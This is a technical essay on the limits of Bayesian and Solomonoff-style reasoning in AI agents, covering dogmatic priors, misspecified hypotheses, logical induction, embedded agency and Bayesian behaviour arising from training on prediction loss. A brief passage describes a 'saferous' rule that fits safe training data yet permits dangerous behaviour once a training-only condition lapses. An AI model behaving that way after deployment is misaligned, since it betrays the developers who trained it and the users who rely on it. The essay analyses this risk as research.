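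The model supports the convergence claim to the extent that easier computation brings an agent closer to the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods, but it doesn't guarantee that this posterior is worth approaching. With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent that hears from two reporters gives each report half its proper weight, which exactly offsets its failure to notice the copying. If computation became easier and the agent still didn't notice the copying, its credences would get worse.

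## Bad priors and hypothesis classes that omit the truth

An agent with unlimited computation can always find the exact posterior, but the posterior depends on the prior, and data alone don't determine the prior. No Free Lunch theorems make this precise. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate them with the rules on the numbers from 0 to 18 that their imaginary creatures carried.

Suppose an unknown rule has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. An agent has seen it return 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and wants to know what it returns for 0. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of the 19 outputs, so $19^{16}$ rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Equal numbers of these rules give each possible output for 0, so an agent that began with equal credence in every rule still gives each output a credence of 1/19, and can do no better than a random guess.

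Most people would guess that the rule returns whatever number it receives. But this rule fits the three observations equally well:

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

Here "mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. The rule returns 9 for 0, and it gives a different answer from the obvious rule for every number except 4, 8 and 11.

According to statistical learning theory, one should choose a rule from a small class, because a large class can fit almost anything. The obvious rule belongs to the class $a_1x + a_0$, which has 361 members, but the odd rule belongs to the class $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which also has 361. The same mathematics applies to both classes, so a preference for the first has to come from a prior, even if the second seems rigged to fit the data.

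Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent has fully solved a thousand such problems, and the rule was simple every time. We can treat the series as one larger rule that maps each problem's number to its solution. The same counting argument then applies, so the possible continuations are split evenly among all the solutions to the next problem. The agent can use its past results as evidence for a simple rule only if it already expects the next problem to resemble the earlier ones.

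Ebtekar and colleagues suppose that developers train a system on safe responses, and that some condition holds throughout training but not afterwards. A response is "saferous" if it is safe and the condition holds, or if it is dangerous and the condition does not hold. The training data fit "be saferous" exactly as well as "be safe".

### The choice of programming language

Solomonoff's prior breaks these ties in favour of short programs, but a program's length depends on the language. Suppose that in some language the one-bit program "0" prints twenty 0s and then 1s forever, and every other working program consists of fifty 1s followed by the code of a program in an ordinary language. This language can still express every program, but after twenty 0s, a Solomonoff predictor that uses it gives odds of more than 500 trillion to one that the next symbol is a 1.

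If the next symbol is another 0, it rules out the one-bit program, and from then on the predictor makes the same forecasts as one that uses the ordinary language. Its total log loss is at most 50 bits higher on any sequence. This is an example of the invariance theorem, by which changing the language changes the total loss by at most a constant.

The constant hardly matters over an infinite sequence, but it can matter a great deal at any finite time. The designer could have chosen a million 0s instead of twenty, or 5,000 bits instead of 50. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that a universal prior can distribute its probability over sequences of any fixed length in any way at all. Sterkenburg similarly points out that, for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that give it probabilities differing by any factor.

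In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a most natural language by imagining universal machines that simulate one another at random, with short translations more likely than long ones. He tried to work out how often each machine would come up in the long run, but no stable long-run frequencies exist.

### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

A bad language adds a fixed number of bits to a predictor's loss, but it can deprive an agent of nearly all the reward it could have earned. Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with what they call the dogmatic prior. They start from any policy a computer can follow, such as always pulling arm A of the two-armed slot machine. They then describe an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.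 The dogmatic prior puts nearly all its weight on this environment and the rest on the usual mixture.

Suppose the usual mixture gets 1% of the weight, and we measure long-run reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent tries arm B, it expects at most 0.01, because it is 99% sure of getting nothing. It therefore pulls arm A for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Meanwhile, its credence in the threatening environment stays at 99%, because that environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions about an agent that obeys.

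This agent updates perfectly, and the true environment is among its hypotheses. It would predict well, since the dogmatic prior adds only about 7 bits to its total prediction loss, but the same prior can keep it choosing the wrong arm forever.

The result applies to much more than slot machines. If an agent earns a reward for each symbol it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of them right, whereas random guessing would get half. The prior cannot do this if the agent cares only about its next reward. It also cannot do this in a class of environments where the agent can recover from every mistake, provided the agent looks further and further ahead.

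Another prior scrambles the effects of actions, so that every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the Gödel prior, which prevents the time-limited AIXI*tl* from acting at all. The Legg-Hutter intelligence score also depends on the prior, and under some universal priors an agent that does nothing gets very nearly the highest possible score.

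Nobody would choose the dogmatic prior on purpose. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language might exclude such priors, but someone would still have to choose that language. Ordinary priors can have a milder form of the same fault. The agent that gave arm B a credence of 0.1 also never tried it, even though its prior wasn't designed to make it fail. Adding exploration helps, but the agent then risks walking into traps.

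### A prior built on what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Someone who wants to convey the text of *Hamlet* could send the whole play, a compressed file, or a one-line command that downloads it. The title is enough if the recipient knows the play by heart. Similarly, a program can be very short if it can look up the information it needs.

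Their predictor, $M^q$, is Solomonoff's predictor with access to a store of information $q$, such as a snapshot of the internet. Let $x$ be the data, $\mu_p$ a rival predictor with code $p$, and $L$ the total log loss. They prove that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p : x) + c, \qquad MI^q(p : x) = \log \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

where $M^{p,q}$ is the same predictor with access to the rival's code as well, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. In words, a rival can win by little more than the number of bits its code would have told the learner about the data.

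For example, a rival whose code lists the results of the next thousand tosses of a fair coin will win by about 1,000 bits. But nobody could write that code in advance, and the paper also proves that no short program can be expected to produce such information, even if it uses random numbers.

The bound improves on the older one, which allows regret as large as the rival's program. For a trained network that takes up a gigabyte, the older bound is 8 billion bits. If the learner's store already contains that network, the new bound limits regret to about the length of a command that runs it.

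This may not remove the arbitrariness. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if the store is finite, their predictor is Solomonoff's original predictor on a different machine, one with the store built in. The choice of language then becomes a choice of what to store and how easy each item is to find. They reply that a learner doesn't choose its vantage point. What a system can look up is a fact about the system that an engineer could check.

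That seems a real improvement, but it leaves some choices open. The reference machine still determines $c$, and they suggest that people agree on a machine that keeps such constants small. It also matters whether the learner treats past data as background or as evidence. If it has been predicting a long run of 0s all along, its probability for a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If it instead stores the run as background and starts afresh, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number. Both methods use the same information and satisfy the theorem.

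The guarantee is also only relative to other predictors. If the unknown rule on 19 numbers is the odd one, the predictor will probably be wrong about 0, but so will any other predictor without inside information. The theorem covers only log loss. If we count wrong guesses, some sequence makes the universal predictor wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on that sequence at least half the time. The dogmatic prior satisfies the same bound with about 7 bits added to $c$, so the bound doesn't rule out an agent that refuses to explore.

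So the proposal moves the arbitrariness from the choice of programming language to the question of what a learner has access to. This is an improvement because people can investigate that question, whereas the original theory gives no reason to favour one language over another.

### Coins that are not on the list

Universal priors at least include every computable hypothesis. Real learners consider far fewer, and the truth may not be among them, which statisticians call misspecification.

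Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.375. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, an agent that started at even odds gives odds of about 4 quadrillion to one on 0.7, and it will forecast heads with a probability of 0.7 forever.

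The regret bound still holds, so the agent never falls more than one bit behind the 0.7 hypothesis. But over a million tosses it will fall about 33,000 bits behind someone who forecasts 0.6. It would also pay £0.69 for a ticket worth £0.60, as often as anyone offered. Its posterior doesn't show that anything is wrong, although a count of the heads would.

If the posterior concentrates on a single hypothesis, it will be the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, or equivalently the lowest expected log loss. That hypothesis may not be the one whose probability is numerically closest to the true one. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the agent considers only the hypotheses that this probability is 1 or 0.6, it ends up certain of 0.6, because the first tail rules out 1.

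The posterior may also never settle. The statistician Robert Berk studied this possibility in 1966. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 1/4 and 3/4. Each head now multiplies the odds on 3/4 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails:

$$\text{odds on } 3/4 = 3^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

This lead is a random walk, so with probability 1 it keeps returning to zero and eventually passes any limit in both directions. The agent therefore keeps switching between being almost certain of 3/4 and almost certain of 1/4. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96% chance that the agent is more than 99.8% sure of one of these two false hypotheses.

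Learning has made this agent's forecasts worse. Before the first toss, it averaged its two hypotheses and gave heads a probability of 0.5, which was correct. If it had kept that forecast, it would have lost 1 bit per toss, the lowest expected loss possible on a fair coin. Once it is nearly certain of either hypothesis, it loses about 1.21 bits per toss on average.

### Giving the evidence less weight

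The problem with the two coins can also arise for agents with much longer lists of hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found trouble in one of the most common models in statistics. In their simulations, a learner predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of up to 50 measurements, only four of which matter. The learner's hypotheses differ in how many measurements they use, but in all of them the random noise is equally large everywhere.

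When this assumption was true, standard Bayesian learning did very well. The researchers then replaced about half of the data with points where every measurement and the quantity being predicted were zero, and increased the noise in the rest to compensate. The best available hypothesis still used the right four measurements with the right weights, and it fitted the new points perfectly. Yet the learner moved its credence to hypotheses with more and more measurements, predicted badly, and was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data when the list had 100 measurements instead of 50. The results suggest, but do not prove, that it would never recover with an unlimited list.

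This happens partly because a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any single hypothesis in it. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 loses 1 bit per toss, while each hypothesis alone loses 1.21 bits. In the simulations, a mixture of complicated hypotheses had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. Bayes' rule favours whatever lowers log loss, so it kept the complicated hypotheses, even though their predictions had larger squared errors. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

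Their repair gives the evidence less weight by raising the likelihood ratio to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues do the same in their model of people who find updating effortful, but here the reason is that the hypotheses may be wrong. The agent follows Bayes' rule when $\eta$ is 1 and never learns when $\eta$ is 0.

The method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and computes the average log loss, on each new point, of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier points. It then picks the value with the lowest total loss. Scoring the forecast of the whole posterior mixture instead, as a Bayesian would, tends to give a value near 1, which is almost standard Bayesian updating and so doesn't fix the problem.

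In one example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. It did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the assumption about noise was true, and far better when that assumption was false. Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose their example to cause problems, and say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same problems. Some standard non-Bayesian methods, including cross-validation, also had serious problems with their example.

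A Bayesian could fix this by including hypotheses in which the noise varies, but someone has to think of them first. SafeBayes doesn't supply missing hypotheses either. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.1, the agent with the 60% coin still becomes certain of 0.7, only more slowly.

The simulations do count against one premise of the convergence argument, that correcting an agent's losses brings it closer to Bayes' rule. If training penalises a learner's squared errors and its hypotheses are wrong in this way, the learner can reduce those errors by moving away from the rule.

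### When opinions have to merge

Even if capable agents did converge on Bayes' rule, they might not converge on the same beliefs. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, which guarantees that a mixture learns the truth when the truth is among its hypotheses, also applies to two agents who see the same evidence. If each gives nonzero probability to every event the other considers possible, then each is certain beforehand that their forecasts will converge.

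Suppose two agents consider only 0.2 and 0.7 as the probability of heads for the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One starts at even odds and the other at a million to one against 0.7. On average, the second agent needs only about 38 more tosses to become as confident in 0.7 as the first. Both soon settle on 0.7, which is wrong, because neither considered the true value of 0.6.

Suppose a third agent considers 0.5 and 0.9 instead. After the same tosses it becomes certain of 0.5, while the others are certain of 0.7. If a ticket costs £0.60 and pays £1 on heads, the first two agents buy it and the third refuses, although all three have followed Bayes' rule. The theorem doesn't apply, because the first two began with some credence that 70% of tosses would be heads in the long run, and the third had none.

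Solomonoff predictors give positive weight to every computable source, so if one of these sources generates the data, their forecasts merge with probability 1, even if they use different programming languages. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never merge.

Computable approximations to Solomonoff induction lack even this guarantee, since two of them may disagree forever about data from a computable source. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff induction point to approximations when critics object that no one can run it, and they answer the charge that its programming language is chosen arbitrarily by saying that the choice stops mattering with enough data. They can't give both answers, because the choice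 may keep mattering for the approximations. This is a serious objection to relying on convergence in real systems, all of which are computable.

Agents that act can also disagree because they collect different evidence. Suppose two AIXI agents face identical slot machines. One has a prior that leads it to try arm B, and the other has the dogmatic prior, but both priors give positive weight to the same environments. If B pays 1 every time, the first agent learns this on its first pull and stays with B. The second pulls A forever and correctly predicts everything it sees. A single pull of B would change its beliefs, but it expects to receive no further reward if it pulls B.

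## Uncertainty about logic and about oneself

A designer can help the agent in the 60% coin example by adding 0.6 to its list of hypotheses. A longer list doesn't fix two other gaps in the standard ideal. An idealised Bayesian agent can't be unsure about mathematics, and AIXI has no hypothesis describing a world that contains AIXI. Researchers have proposed replacements for the parts of the ideal that cause these problems, and some give up conditionalisation.

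### The 87,653rd digit of pi

Someone who can't look up the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. A coherent agent can't do this, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. A coherent agent must be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, and a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, the agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and if the digit isn't a 7, the agent must give 7 a credence of 0. The agent must therefore know the digit before doing any arithmetic.

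The usual Dutch book argument doesn't help, because it implies that the sensible credence of 0.1 is irrational. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy a £1 ticket on 7 from the agent for 10p if the digit is 7, or sell the agent the same ticket for 10p if it isn't. Unlike the bookmaker in the urn example, he is using inside information, but it doesn't count as such in the argument, because the digit is the same in every possible situation. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this complaint in 1990.

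Bayes' rule also doesn't cover how the agent could find out the digit, because it changes credences in response to observations, and a person can learn the digit just by calculating. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed letting an agent violate coherence until it has proved the relevant implication, but this permits a credence of 0.9 as well as 0.1.

### Evidence that everyone already had

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a related difficulty. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that general relativity gives the right amount, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory. But if E is the shift and a Bayesian is already certain of it, then

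$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = P(H)$$

and E can't raise the agent's credence in general relativity at all. The idealised agent avoids the problem only because it had general relativity on its list from the beginning and gave it credit as soon as astronomers measured the shift. Physicists had to wait for someone to think of the theory.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, namely that general relativity implies the already known shift in Mercury's orbit. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a credence of 0.2, and thinks it has a 0.9 chance of implying the shift if it is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. When the calculation shows that the theory does imply the shift, her credence rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. This is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, but it requires an agent that can be unsure what its theories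 imply. Eells found flaws in Garber's argument, and the general question of what credences to have in unproved logical claims remained open.

### Prices that no quick trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues answer the question with a market. On each day $n$, the agent gives every mathematical statement a price between £0 and £1, which serves as the agent's credence in that statement. Anyone can buy or sell shares in a statement at its price, and each share pays £1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process adds proved theorems to a list.

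A trader is a strategy for buying and selling each day in response to the prices so far. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to work out its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. To value its holdings, consider every way of assigning true and false to the statements that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. Call each such assignment $W$, and let $T_i$ be the trade on day $i$. The trader exploits the agent if the set of values

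$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\textstyle\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) : \text{any day } n,\ \text{any } W \text{ still possible on day } n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it can make unlimited profit while risking only a fixed sum. An agent meets the logical induction criterion, and counts as a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a share in "this digit is a 7" pays £1 if true, and the agent prices it at 8p for each of many distant digits of π. A trader can buy one share, wait until someone calculates the digit, and then buy the next. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader gains 2p a share on average, or about £20 for every thousand shares, and never has more than one unsettled share at risk. If the price were 12p, the trader could profit by selling instead. The agent can avoid unlimited losses only by moving its prices toward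 10p, provided that no quick method predicts the digits better. Once someone calculates a digit, its price goes to £0 or £1.

A trader can profit from a bad price without knowing whether the statement being priced is true. Suppose theorists have proved that at least one of two statements is true but can't tell which. The agent sells shares that pay £1 if a statement is true, pricing them at 20p for the first statement and 30p for the second. Ten shares of each cost £5 in total and will be worth at least £10. When exactly one of several possibilities is true, the same kind of trade pushes an agent to make its credences in them add up to 1, even if it can't work out which one is true.

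*Logical Induction* proves that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program considers more traders each day, combines their strategies into a single trader, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. To ensure that such prices exist, the theory requires traders to respond smoothly to prices. Otherwise, there would be no acceptable price for the statement "my price today is below 50p". A trader could buy it at any price below 50p, when it is true, and sell it at 50p or above, when it is false. If the trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

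The resulting agent can become confident of a mathematical claim before it has a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove that it does so for every input, and it takes longer and longer to run as the input grows. For large enough $n$, the agent is nearly certain by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ will be 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them.

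### How much of Bayes survives

The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books. A textbook Bayesian must not be open to any sure loss, however small and however much calculation it takes to find. A logical inductor can lose a limited total to a trader that stays within the criterion's computational limits, and any amount to a trader that exceeds them. Its prices may therefore be incoherent on any given day, but they converge and are fully coherent in the limit.

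The program searches for new prices each day instead of updating the previous day's prices by Bayes' rule, and the prices can change because of a calculation as well as an observation. According to one theorem, any logical inductor still meets the criterion if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero and its prices on every other day are left unchanged. A Bayesian that gave a statement zero credence on day 23 could never raise it again by conditionalising.

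Logical inductors still have a looser form of conditional probability. The agent's credence in A given B is its price for "A and B" divided by its price for B. Early on, this ratio can exceed 1 (prices of 0.12 and 0.01 give 12), so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They prove that the resulting conditional prices meet the logical induction criterion for the theory with B added as an axiom, so these prices eventually become as reasonable as those of any other logical inductor.

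The theory also applies to ordinary sequences of observations. The limiting prices define a predictor whose total log loss never exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor by more than a fixed number of bits, while on some sequences Solomonoff's predictor loses arbitrarily many more bits. AIXI Labs lists as open the question of whether some limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. By this measure one already exists, although its limiting prices, like Solomonoff's predictions, cannot be computed exactly.

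Logical induction is wholly impractical for real systems, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't propose using it in them. They say its running time is abysmal, and nobody can compute how long it will take to learn a given pattern. It has no way to choose which conjectures to spend more computation on. They also claim only weak success with the problem of old evidence. The agent gets better at finding patterns in data it has already seen, but it does so by trying every quick trading strategy, which explains very little about how Einstein arrived at his theory.

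### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI is also limited in what it can believe about itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is computing his thoughts. Critics often worry that AIXI in a robot's body would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it can't consider the hypothesis that its decisions depend on that head. A designer could penalise damage, much as pain does for people, but the protection would come from the designer's choice of rewards, not from AIXI's understanding of itself.

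AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and by Putnam's argument no program can compute the forecasts of AIXI's predictor. AIXI's choices depend on forecasts like these and are at least as hard to compute, so none of its hypotheses includes AIXI itself. None includes a second AIXI either, since the second is just as hard to compute as the first.

Giving the agent less computing power doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent considers a million programs, running them one at a time for up to a second each. It needs about a million seconds to make a decision, so it is far too slow to be one of the programs it considers. Two agents can't simply simulate each other either. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that if each agent has to simulate the other to predict what it will do, neither simulation can finish.

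A well-known result in the Bayesian theory of games is that players in an endlessly repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone, if each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and these agents don't meet it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily the condition fails in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in a single round but both do better if both cooperate.

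Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them, so two Bayesian players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, a player could have reason to cooperate just after the other has defected, hoping to restore cooperation. None of the strategies they consider does that, so a Bayesian player's strategy may not be among those the other considers.

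Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct fix, treating AIXI's own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. A hypothesis gains weight if it correctly predicted what the agent did, so the agent's choices become evidence about its world. They call this agent joint AIXI and test it on a world that returns the agent's last action as its reward. Although a person would notice this pattern within a few rounds, joint AIXI's forecasts never settle on the right answer for some sequences of actions, because those actions are too hard to compute and disturb what it learns about everything else.

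Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1 fixes this for every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the fix also works in environments with randomness. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself, so they haven't proved that it would fail in practice.

### Reflective oracles

Another repair gives programs access to a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, it answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

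This last rule prevents a contradiction. A program can ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. Logical induction handles its self-referring statement similarly, by ruling out a sudden jump from buying to selling.

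With such an oracle, agents no longer have to be harder to compute than the worlds they consider. Leike and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for the relevant priors over that class. Each agent can therefore have a Bayesian prior over the others' strategies that contains a grain of truth. If the agents also have to learn what game they are in, being Bayes-optimal isn't enough, because they may avoid exploring, as AIXI does. Agents that use Thompson sampling do explore, and Leike and colleagues prove that they come within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium in every computable environment. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a real computer could approximate these agents, given enough time.

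Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there are many reflective oracles and the result requires all the agents to use the same one, so someone would have had to design the agents to be compatible. That is reasonable to assume for copies of one system but strange for competitors built by different companies. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is underappreciated, partly because it is easier to approximate than the original. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear what we could learn from it about an agent that improves itself.

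*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device in a family of "embedded AIXI" agents. When these agents share a reflective oracle, each considers hypotheses in which the universe contains several of them, and their behaviour converges to a kind of equilibrium defined by their own beliefs. The paper proves the grain of truth property for a version built on different mathematics, provided the agents look only a limited number of steps ahead and accept a nearly optimal action. Both versions still start from a universal prior, so they inherit its arbitrariness.

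Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is only a string of bits in the universe's memory, and the universe can overwrite those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to include every problem of being embedded, but doubt that much can be learned about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

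Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops the requirement that the true world match one of the agent's hypotheses exactly. Kosoy argues that even AIXI isn't entitled to assume that its environment is computable, since that assumption rules out environments containing other AIXIs. In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each act by its lowest expected value across the set.

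Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket costs £5 and pays £10 if it names the right colour.

| | Expected gain if red has probability 0.4 | Expected gain if red has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the red ticket | −£1 | £2 | −£1 |
| Buy the blue ticket | £1 | −£2 | −£2 |
| Buy neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A Bayesian who settled on 0.55 would buy the red ticket for an expected gain of £0.50. The infra-Bayesian buys neither ticket, but would buy the red one if its price fell below £4. Its caution may lead it to turn down a good bet, but if the true distribution is anywhere in the set, its expected gain is at least as high as it calculated.

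A set can also describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In the world that returns the agent's last action, the hypothesis could be "the reward always equals the last action", which doesn't specify what the actions will be. The set would contain every distribution that satisfies this rule, including those that no program can compute. So the agent can have a true hypothesis about a world that is too complicated for it to model fully.

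Updating becomes more complicated, because an agent that conditionalised each distribution separately might abandon a plan that it had judged best before it saw the evidence. In the theory, the agent therefore also records how much value each distribution assigned to the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. The result of an update can then depend on the agent's utilities, which do not appear in Bayes' rule.

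### What this does to the convergence claim

If a limited agent can at best resemble a logical inductor, the convergence claim would have to be that more capable agents can avoid exploitation by traders with more computing power, not that they come closer to conditionalising at every step. Such an agent would often change its credences without observing anything new, and an observer who compared it with a logically omniscient Bayesian would count many of these changes as errors.

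Agents may also have no single endpoint to converge toward, since many different agents meet the logical induction criterion and there are many reflective oracles. Some desirable properties can't be combined. For example, an agent's credence in a general law of arithmetic should approach 1 as it checks every case, but Garrabrant and colleagues report that no method a computer can approximate both does this and is coherent in the limit.

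Greater capability doesn't obviously remove an agent's uncertainty about itself, either. An agent that becomes faster can simulate its old rivals, but it still can't simulate itself or new rivals that match its speed. AIXI Labs counts this among the open questions about its convergence claim.

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that all these theories keep Bayes as a special case. This is most convincing for reflective AIXI, which updates by Bayes' rule exactly as AIXI does and differs only in what its hypotheses can describe. An infra-Bayesian whose sets each contain one distribution is an ordinary Bayesian, and would move to 0.8 after a red ball. But infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that can't narrow their hypotheses down that far. A logical inductor's beliefs become coherent only in the limit, which no running system reaches. So the reply supports convergence only for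 problems in which the agent can list the possibilities and work out what they imply.

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth suggests that objections about embeddedness may matter less for AI that improves fairly slowly, as he thinks it is doing now. Earlier theorists worried about a program that rewrites itself and must prove that its successor is trustworthy, which runs into limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. In practice, he says, self-improvement looks more like faster software engineering. He thinks AIXI's theory has described today's systems fairly accurately so far.

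This seems a good answer to worries about self-rewriting programs. It is a weaker answer for systems that must predict other systems like themselves, because the grain of truth problem arises however slowly they improve. Wyeth also makes an exception for trained systems that might stop pursuing reward once they realise that their rewards are just another part of the physical world. He says his remaining confusion about such cases feels "somewhat embedded agency shaped", though he isn't confident that embedded agency is the right way to think about them.

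## How training on prediction can produce Bayesian updating

Developers train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next symbol in a great many sequences. They score its forecasts by log loss and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce that loss. They don't write in a prior or Bayes' rule, but under certain conditions the network with the lowest possible loss makes exactly the forecasts a Bayesian would make. So for prediction, training can supply a process that the convergence argument needs, one that detects and corrects departures from Bayes' rule.

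### Why log loss favours the posterior prediction

Suppose a designer trains a network on simulated coin tosses. For each sequence, a computer picks a probability of heads, $\theta$, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and uses it for every toss. The network receives the tosses one at a time and forecasts the next, but is not given $\theta$.

Consider its forecast after heads, heads, tails, heads. Averaged over all the coins, the probability of these four tosses, and of the same four followed by another head, are

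$$\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{20}, \qquad \int_0^1 \theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{30}$$

So out of 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 begin this way, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. The forecast with the lowest average log loss is the frequency of heads among those continuations, 2/3. If the network instead forecast 3/4, the share of heads so far, its average loss here would be 0.943 bits rather than 0.918.

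A Bayesian with a uniform prior over $\theta$ also forecasts 2/3. The network produces the same forecast without being given a prior, because how the computer chooses coins acts as the prior. If every training coin had been fair, the best forecast would have been 1/2 regardless of the earlier flips.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a short general proof, which amounts to the same two steps. Fix what the network has seen so far, $x$, and consider all the training sequences that begin with $x$. Log loss is strictly proper, so the best forecast is the frequency of each next symbol among those sequences. They come from various tasks $\nu$, such as different coins, and the share that comes from $\nu$ is the posterior probability of $\nu$ given $x$. The best forecast is therefore

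$$P(\text{next} \mid x) = \sum_\nu P(\nu \mid x)\;\nu(\text{next} \mid x)$$

This is the forecast of a Bayesian mixture whose prior probability for each task is that task's frequency in training. If the tasks were computer programs, and shorter programs were more common in the right proportion, the mixture would be Solomonoff's predictor.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, express the result in terms of distance. If $\xi$ is the mixture and $\rho$ is the network, the network's average loss on whole sequences is

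$$\text{loss}(\rho) = H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the network, which is zero only if their predictions are identical. Any reduction in this loss therefore brings the network closer to the Bayesian mixture.

### When the network is only nearly optimal

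The proof shows which forecasts are best but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The network must be large enough to represent them and able to store the information they depend on, which for the coins is the number of heads and tails. Training must adjust the weights until the loss reaches its minimum. The tasks the network is later given must also resemble those in training, since the training tasks supplied its prior.

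Real training at best gets close to the minimum loss, and Li and Teng calculate how badly a network can still predict on a rare task when the remaining gap is small. Suppose one task in a million produces a fixed sequence with a distinctive opening that no other task produces. A network predicts perfectly except that after this opening it gives each of the next 10,000 bits a probability of 0.5, though it could have predicted them with near certainty. Its average loss per training sequence is only 0.01 bits above the minimum.

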